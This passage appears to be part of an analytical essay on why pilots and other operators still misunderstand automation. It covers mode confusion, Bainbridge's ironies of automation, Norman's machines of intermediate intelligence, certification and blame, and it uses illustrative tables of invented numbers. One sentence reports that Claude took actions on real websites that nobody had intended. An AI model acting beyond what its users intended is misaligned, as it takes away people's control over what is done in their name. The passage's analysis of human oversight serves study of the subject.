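Neither early list, as Gawron summarises them, includes mode confusion. It became a prominent subject once aircraft had many more modes, although Eastern 401 was already an example. So the problems have changed somewhat over the decades, but most of what worried Edwards still worried the working group.

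### What got better

By 2013, the commercial accident rate was the lowest it had ever been, according to PARC/CAST, and automation had contributed significantly to that record. In Strauch's rough comparison for the United States, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual around 1983, but when he wrote in 2017, the two most recent fatal ones were the 777 crash in 2013 and one in 2009. With so few accidents, a single bad year can change the comparison, but the fall from several a year to one every few years is large. Strauch also reports declines in accidents at refineries and nuclear power stations.

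After 1980, airlines replaced almost their entire fleets with more automated aircraft, and flying became safer. This counts against the suspicion in 1980 that cockpits were already more automated than was best. It does not prove that automation caused the improvement, because training, procedures, engines and oversight improved too. But if automation had been doing serious harm overall, those other improvements would have had to outweigh it by a wide margin.

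A more specific success credited to automation is preventing "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. Eastern 401 was one such crash, and the NTSB used it to urge the FAA to speed up a rule on ground-proximity warnings. Later systems also predict whether the aircraft's path leads towards high ground and warn the crew in time to turn or climb. According to PARC/CAST, mandatory terrain warnings and approach procedures with vertical guidance have significantly reduced the risk.

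Two crashes described by Strauch show why such warnings are useful. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A310 near Kathmandu were searching their flight computer for navigation points while the aircraft flew on towards the Himalayas. A few years later, a captain approaching Cali, Colombia, reprogrammed the computer to fly directly to a beacon without realising that this deleted the points in between. The crew were still trying to find one of them as the aircraft flew off course, and it hit a mountain after they turned back. A terrain warning can get a crew to climb before they have worked out what the computer has done.

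Terrain warnings can therefore reduce deaths without reducing misunderstandings. Changes aimed at the misunderstandings themselves were less successful. After 1996, regulators wrote new rules for autopilot design, manufacturers changed some displays so pilots would look for the active mode in the right place, and many airlines trained crews to watch for mode changes. PARC/CAST judged these measures only partly successful. Several airlines thought they had emphasised modes so much that crews paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

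For the long term, the working group recommended fewer, simpler modes and better feedback for pilots when the mode changes. Researchers had been asking for much the same since Sarter and Woods's survey 20 years earlier.

According to Gawron, pilots who responded to BASI's 1998 survey did not think their aircraft had too much automation, although they reported trouble with modes and feedback, as well as gaps in their knowledge.

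### Why the counts cannot settle the trend

A growing share of accidents involving automation would not show that automation was becoming more dangerous. The share depends on how many other accidents happen and on how many aircraft are highly automated. With invented numbers:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million flights | 4 | 1 |
| Share involving automation | 25% | 50% |
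| Automation-related accidents per million flights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of flights in highly automated aircraft | 25% | 100% |
| Automation-related accidents per million highly automated flights | 4 | 0.5 |

Although the share has doubled, the risk on each highly automated flight has fallen by seven eighths. This calculation assumes that all automation-related accidents happened in highly automated aircraft. It also leaves out how many accidents those flights would have had with less automation, which nobody can observe directly.

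Falling accident numbers, on the other hand, can make it look as if misunderstandings have become rarer when they haven't. If crews misunderstood their automation twice as often as before, but warnings and colleagues caught 19 cases in 20 instead of 9 in 10, the number of accidents would stay the same. PARC/CAST found that pilots often correct problems before they become dangerous, and that few data sources record these corrections.

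Voluntary incident reports have a further weakness, because their number depends on people's willingness to write them:

Number of reports = number of events × share of events that people report

If the number of events halves but the share reported triples, the number of reports rises by half. Something like this may have happened after 1996, when airlines expanded their voluntary reporting programmes. The working group warned that the frequency of such reports does not represent the frequency of events.

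The labels for errors have also changed. On older airliners, a pilot tuned a radio beacon, set a course and engaged the autopilot to follow it. If he set the wrong course, people called it a navigation error, even though the autopilot was flying the aircraft. A pilot who enters the wrong waypoint into a flight management system today makes much the same mistake, but an analyst will probably record it as an automation error. In 1973, the NTSB attributed the crash of Eastern 401 to distraction and poor monitoring. An analyst using the 2013 categories could also list it under mode awareness and loss of situation awareness.

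Researchers have also become much more interested in these failures. Strauch found that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation by late 2016, and that ten more appeared within about two weeks. People who know what to look for will find cases that earlier investigators missed or described differently. The working group could code only what investigators had written, and it noted that agencies around the world emphasise different topics.

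Observing ordinary flights avoids some of these problems, because it includes flights on which nothing goes wrong. But the 40 percent figure for modes was a share of poorly rated performances, so it does not measure how often crews in general became confused. Crews may also be more careful with an observer in the cockpit.

To measure a trend, observers would have to watch a random sample of flights every few years and apply the same definitions each time. They would need to count the mode changes and how many the crew noticed late or not at all, and record who or what caught each mistake. A fall in missed changes would show that crews understood their automation better. If crews missed as many as before but warnings caught more of them, flying would have become safer even though crews understood the automation no better.

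## Explanations for why the problems persist

Pilots in 2013 still had difficulties that Edwards had foreseen in 1976. Researchers have traced the problem to the way designers divide work, the limits of the machines, mistaken beliefs about automation, commercial and institutional pressures, and the arrival of new users. These explanations point to different remedies. Ignorance alone cannot explain why the difficulties persist, since airlines and regulators read accident reports and act on them.

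### What designers leave to people

The best-known explanation comes from Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, whose title Strauch later borrowed. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what one would expect. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but they still leave them the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

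1. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including any trouble the designers did not foresee.
2. To deal with trouble, an operator needs practised skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
3. People acquire and keep these mainly by running the process themselves.
4. Automation runs the process for them nearly all the time.
5. Operators therefore have to do the hardest part of the job with the least preparation.

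Gawron gives an example of what designers can miss. The DC-9's wind-shear warning stayed off for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. In July 1994, a DC-9 at Charlotte met severe wind shear 275 feet above the ground while its flaps were moving, and crashed.

Operators in manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, because they needed an up-to-date picture of what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from automation has no such time and acts, in Bainbridge's words, "on the basis of minimum information". Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

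Monitoring automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the Royal Majesty did something similar when they plotted the GPS position every hour.

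A company also installs a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. An undated blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her paper to offices where AI agents do the work and a person watches them. The post relies on analogy, but the arrangement is clearly similar to the one Bainbridge described.

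Checking is sometimes easier than deciding, however. A programmer can run tests on code that he could not have written. Checking becomes impossible when the only way to check a decision is to make it again, or when a bad result appears too late to correct. Bainbridge similarly advised that machines that check people should usually check the effects of an action, because this requires no assumption about the person's strategy.

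If automation handles every case, the first premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow. But Bainbridge wrote that "there will always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems," because some tasks are not worth the cost of automating and the public will not accept dangerous systems without people in them. These reasons may not always hold, since automation can become cheaper and public opinion can change.

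She also recommended full automation for failures that develop within seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors. If designers could not make the automatic response reliable, and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slightly slower failures, operators could gain time with a manual response they had practised often in a realistic simulator. Boeing's plan for the 737 MAX did not meet this standard, because it relied on pilots to respond within three seconds to an MCAS failure, which they had never practised for.

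Even full automation may move a misunderstanding to other people instead of ending it. Elish (2019) reports in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Google gave up on self-driving cars that would hand control to a person only in difficult situations, because it did not think it could reasonably solve the handover problem. A car that never hands over control leaves its passengers nothing to do, but the drivers around it still have to predict its behaviour. Elish noticed a surprising number of rear-end collisions among the accidents Google made public between 2015 and 2017. Perhaps the cars were more cautious than the drivers behind them expected, although stop-and-go traffic could also explain the pattern.

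The third premise can also be challenged, because people can practise without running the real process. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about, but operators can learn general strategies for unfamiliar ones. She concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs help, might require the greatest investment in training. Her explanation therefore depends partly on employers' unwillingness to pay for practice. It would be seriously weakened if crews with plenty of recent practice handled failures no better than other crews.

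Fewer accidents overall would not refute her, because her argument concerns what happens once the automation has failed. Suppose that operators catch fewer failures as the failures become rarer:

| Automation | Failures in 10,000 tasks | Share the operator catches | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Intermediate | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Advanced | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

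With these invented numbers, the operator gets steadily worse at catching failures, as Bainbridge would expect, but the advanced machine is still much the safest. Replacing the simple machine with the intermediate one makes things worse, because the machine fails a fifth as often but the share of failures the operator misses rises sixfold, from 10 to 60 percent. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, ten times the original, so any machine that fails less than a tenth as often as the simple one is an improvement, even if nobody is watching it.

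### Machines of intermediate intelligence

Norman believed that the automation of 1989 was at an intermediate stage, powerful enough to take over from people but unable to handle every abnormality. It also lacked the intelligence to keep people informed as a colleague would, so they learned of trouble too late. He concluded that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent. He disagreed with people who complained of "overautomation" because he thought the machines were not powerful enough.

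Norman thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was applying more and more correction, or that a fuel tank was emptying when it should not be. But the next problem would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. To report anything unusual, a machine would need to monitor its own monitoring and understand what the aircraft's settings implied, and nobody knew how to build such a machine.

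If he was right, the problem should fade as machines become more capable. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are a good test because they converse fluently and can describe their own work. Yet misunderstandings have clearly persisted. GPT-5.2 did far worse when a request arrived in pieces, and Claude took actions on real websites that nobody had intended.

Norman could reply that fluency is only part of what he asked for. His imagined first officer notices that he is correcting more than usual and realises that the captain would want to know. An assistant that builds on a wrong guess can discuss it fluently without detecting that it was a guess. Adding a second model that reread the whole conversation recovered more than half of the lost performance, which gives this reply some support. Stronger models released since then may also do better.

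But the reply makes his theory hard to test, because no evidence could contradict it if every machine that still causes trouble is classed as "intermediate". Researchers would have to specify in advance the ability a machine needs, such as reporting at least 95 percent of its departures from a user's instructions, with few unnecessary reports. If people misunderstood this machine as often as one that did not report its departures, greater intelligence of that kind would not be the solution.

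A lack of machine intelligence also doesn't explain some of the worst cases of missing feedback. The crew of Air France 447 got no clear message about the inconsistent airspeeds, and the Lion Air pilots could not see the angle-of-attack readings. The computers on both aircraft had this information and would not have needed to be more intelligent to show it.

Norman suggested a better explanation for such cases, that automation can work without giving people feedback. A designer whose job is to build a device that controls something is finished once it does so. The lack of feedback matters only when something unexpected happens, so it is easy to miss in routine tests. More capable machines will not change this unless somebody makes informing the operator part of the designer's job.

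### The belief that a machine simply replaces a person

In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) described what he called the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and improve the results without changing the rest of the work. Designers who believe this will plan displays and training for a job that no longer exists once the automation is in use.

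The belief often takes the form of a list of what people do better and what machines do better, a method that goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that such lists cannot improve coordination between people and automation, because automation changes the work and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Designers should therefore ask how people and machines can work together, as well as which should do what.

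In driving, for example, partial automation was partly meant to free drivers from steering and speed control so that they could watch the traffic. But a 2014 review cited by Janssen and colleagues found that drivers became more likely to do things unrelated to driving, less aware of the situation, and slower to respond to alerts. Boeing made a similar assumption when it planned for pilots of earlier 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training.

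Woods also argued that any improvement leads organisations to a new intensity and pace of work, which uses up the relief a machine provides. He called this the law of stretched systems. He quoted a study of the Gulf War which found that equipment meant to reduce operators' fatigue had led commanders to demand more from them. Something similar has happened to airline crews. Norman noted that airliners had recently needed three people in the cockpit, newer ones needed two, and one was enough most of the time. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot in charge during the cruise.

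Woods's law would help to explain why problems return after automation has made a task easier. In an experiment, the task usually stays the same and the participant has less to do, whereas at work a manager can add other tasks or remove a colleague. But Woods's claim that the law applies to every system is too strong. Flying became much safer as it became more automated, so airlines cannot have converted all of the improvement into more output.

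It is also hard to establish that designers hold the belief. Woods inferred it from the claims people make for new technology, and wrote that these claims come "cloaked in different and often quite sophisticated forms". A researcher who expects to find the belief could find it in almost any plan. Designers may also use simple lists because they have no agreed alternative. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) recounts a formal debate in 1997, in which specialists discussed whether anyone could ever divide work between people and machines rationally. Woods was on the side that thought it possible. Janssen and colleagues, drawing on a later paper by Sheridan, write that researchers still disagree about the criteria.

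To test their assumptions, designers could write down how they expect operators' work to change before a system enters service, and researchers could then compare these predictions with what happens. If designers predicted the changes correctly and operators still misunderstood the automation in the usual ways, a false belief about substitution could not be the cause.

### What companies build and regulators certify

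Besides the tendency to automate whatever was possible, Edwards's 1976 list, as Gawron quotes it, included rapid changes in control technology, an uncertain economic outlook, and commercial pressure on manufacturers from their competitors. These factors have little to do with anyone's beliefs about people.

A year later Edwards listed five criteria for choosing automation: engineering feasibility, cost benefit, reliability, accuracy and commercial competition. None of them concerns whether the crew will understand the automation. He also listed seven questions for designers, such as what training to provide and how best to connect the equipment with the crew, but a company could meet all five criteria without answering any of them.

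One explanation is that manufacturers have more incentive to add functions than to make them easy to understand. A buyer can easily see what a new function does and how much labour it saves. The harm from misunderstanding it comes later, in rare events, and falls partly on the crew and passengers.

Adding functions can make a system harder to follow, even if each function is useful. Gawron describes a study by Vakil and Hansman, who measured the complexity of automation in four Boeing aircraft, from the 727 to the 777, by counting the independent paths through it. The transitions between modes had extremely high counts, and the 93 pilots they surveyed identified the same transitions as troublesome. This makes complexity a plausible cause of trouble, but it does not show that competition produced the complexity.

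Competition cannot fully explain the problems, because armed forces have similar ones even though they sell nothing. The Gulf War commanders who used new equipment to demand more from its operators wanted military results. Manufacturers can also have a financial reason to design well, since a crash is extremely expensive for them. Incentives best explain problems that cause frequent trouble but few disasters, or disasters so rare that a company expects to avoid them.

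Certification can preserve bad assumptions as well as bad displays. Elish argues that regulators certify an autopilot as software, although in practice it works together with a pilot. Under the guidance she cites, the autopilot counts as functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot doesn't take over in that time, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned.

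Her claim that no certification covers the interaction is too broad. The guidance she cites is for small aircraft, and the FAA's 2006 guidance on autopilots addresses how crews notice mode changes. But she has identified one way a mistaken operator model can spread. When a standard specifies how quickly a person will respond, every product that relies on it contains the same assumption. Boeing's three-second response time came from FAA guidance, so an engineer could follow the rules and still misjudge how quickly pilots would respond.

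Companies also have an incentive to limit training. Bainbridge thought that very reliable automation might need the most training, but companies often buy automation to save labour and time. The airline training managers who told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time were working under this pressure. Researchers could test the incentive explanation by studying whether misunderstandings become less common after a regulator requires manufacturers to test how well ordinary users understand a system. If the same misunderstandings were as common afterwards, incentives would not be the main obstacle.

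### Blame that stops at the operator

People often explain an accident by finding the person closest to it who could have acted differently. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, write that organisations then usually remove that person, retrain the others, urge them to try harder, and introduce more procedures and automation. Strauch writes that after Three Mile Island, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators altogether. If Bainbridge is right, this remedy would leave any remaining operators even less prepared.

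Woods and Cook's oldest example is from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. The astronomer Bessel later found that observers differed widely from one another. They had to combine the sound of a pendulum clock with what they saw through a telescope, a method that made errors likely for anyone. In 1947, Fitts and Jones reached a similar conclusion about military pilots whom investigators had blamed for crashes. The pilots misread instruments and operated the wrong controls in predictable ways because of how designers had laid out the cockpit.

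Knowing how an event ended makes such blame more likely. In a 1991 study, anaesthesiologists judged the same care more harshly when they believed the patient had suffered a bad outcome. In other experiments, people who knew what had happened overestimated what they or others could have predicted, even after a warning about this bias. An investigator who knows that an aircraft crashed may therefore find it hard to believe the crew had no reason to expect it.

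Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Here the operator, who had only limited control, takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, newspapers emphasised the operators' errors. But managers had not dealt with earlier trouble with the plant's filters, and the operators had no direct indication of how much cooling water was in the steam generator.

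Elish's more recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software did not recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the impact. Press coverage soon focused on the driver, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges.

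Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technician's only way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned was also through patients' reports of pain.

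These cases show that blame can be unfair, but blame explains why the problems persist only if it also prevents people from correcting the design, and it is doubtful that it does. The NTSB blamed the crew of the American Airlines A300 but also criticised the aircraft's displays. The commission on Three Mile Island emphasised human failures but also recommended more attention to how people and equipment work together. Elish examined public perceptions of a few chosen accidents and did not measure what manufacturers did afterwards.

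A better test would compare accidents that involved similar design faults, some officially attributed to operators and others to design, and record how soon the manufacturer changed the design after each one. If the changes took equally long in both groups, blaming operators might be unjust but not the reason the problems persist.

Another, less cynical reason for slow change is that no remedy for unnoticed mode changes has strong evidence behind it. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) complained that 15 years of research had had "remarkably little impact" on industry, engineers and regulators. They based this on their own dealings with these groups. But their book opens with a parable in which managers ask how anyone can know that the proposed changes will be worth the money, and the researchers hesitate.

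Some remedies may even add to the problem. For example, some airlines taught pilots to watch modes so closely that they paid too little attention to the flight path. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to the field of human factors, covering training, procedures and design as well as automation. Companies that have seen one remedy backfire have some reason to be cautious about trying another.

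### New users and new settings

Janssen and colleagues found that research on automation had spread from specialised systems to products for people without professional training. These users often do not know how the automation works or what its limits are. They may underestimate the risks, and they use the product in more varied situations than its designers can easily predict.

Growth in the number of new users could keep misunderstandings common even if everyone learns from experience. Suppose each person has eight misunderstandings in their first year with a new kind of automation, four in the second and two in the third. If everyone starts in the same year, the average falls to two by the third year. But if the number of new users doubles every year, the average in the third year is still six, because four of every seven users are beginners. The average would never fall below about 5.3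 while the doubling continued.

New users can also make the assumptions about people built into automation less accurate. Aircraft designers can count on certain knowledge and reactions when every pilot has qualified on the aircraft, but carmakers have to allow for teenagers, tired commuters and people who have rented the car for a day. If a car's automation is designed only for trained and attentive users, its assumptions will be wrong for many of the people who drive it.

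However, inexperience cannot explain why professional pilots continued to have trouble for decades. Many of Sarter and Woods's participants had long experience and still could not answer basic questions about unusual situations. Experienced pilots may need time to learn a new aircraft, but the problems continue after the first year. The spread of automation to new users therefore explains why the same mistakes appear in new settings better than it explains why they persist where automation has long been used.

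Findings from cockpits may also apply only partly to newer settings for automation. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) asked whether such findings carry over to offices, where software now handles many routine steps. They reviewed 52 papers from one journal, mostly about other kinds of work, and identified effects that seemed relevant, such as loss of skill. Researchers can now test for these effects in offices, but the review does not show how common they are there.

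One important difference between pilots and office workers is how much time they have. An accountant who finds an odd figure can often spend an hour investigating it, while a pilot may have ten seconds. Bainbridge wrote that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". If takeovers are so difficult because time is short, office workers should recover from automation's errors much better than pilots do. But an extra hour may not help if they lack knowledge of a process that software has run for years.

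### Where the explanations differ

Most of these explanations can cover misunderstandings in both directions, though some need help to do so:

| Explanation | Why people misunderstand the automation | Why the automation misjudges people | What should reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover tasks | They lack practice and current information. | Designers assume that operators will be ready to take over. | More practice, or automation that needs no takeover |
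| Intermediate intelligence | The machine cannot tell them what matters. | It cannot interpret what they do or say. | Much more capable machines, or simpler ones |
| Belief in substitution | Designers prepare them for the old job. | Designers assume that people will behave as they did before. | Studying how the work changes |
| Incentives and certification | Clear displays and training cost money. | Standards repeat false assumptions about people. | Different rules and incentives |
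| Blame | Investigators overlook the confusing design. | Nobody corrects the assumptions about the operator. | Investigations that continue beyond the operator's error |
| New users | They have had no training. | They differ from the users the designers had in mind. | Products that untrained people can understand |

Bainbridge's explanation is the most one-sided. It can explain why a machine overestimates a person's ability, because the person loses skills that the design still assumes. But it does not explain why a machine would misread what the person wants. The Nagoya autopilot would have treated the first officer's push as a disturbance however much he had practised. Norman also wrote mainly about what operators need to know, but the limitations that prevent a machine from explaining its actions may well prevent it from understanding operators too.

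Norman and Bainbridge disagree most clearly about machines that are very good but not perfect. Norman's theory implies that people should get better warning of the remaining failures, because a more intelligent machine can explain what is happening. Bainbridge's implies that people will handle those failures worse, because they have had less practice. Both could be right about the same machine if its warnings improved while its operator's skills declined. An experiment to test the two theories would therefore have to vary warning quality and operator practice separately.

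The systems that NHTSA compared with Tesla's Autopilot let drivers steer without switching the automation off, so this more cooperative design was possible. Neither the limits of machine intelligence nor drivers' lack of practice explains why Tesla chose differently. Commercial pressure or a mistaken belief about drivers could have led to Tesla's design, but the comparison does not show the reason. Records of what the engineers expected drivers to do, and which alternatives the company rejected because of cost, could help distinguish these two explanations.
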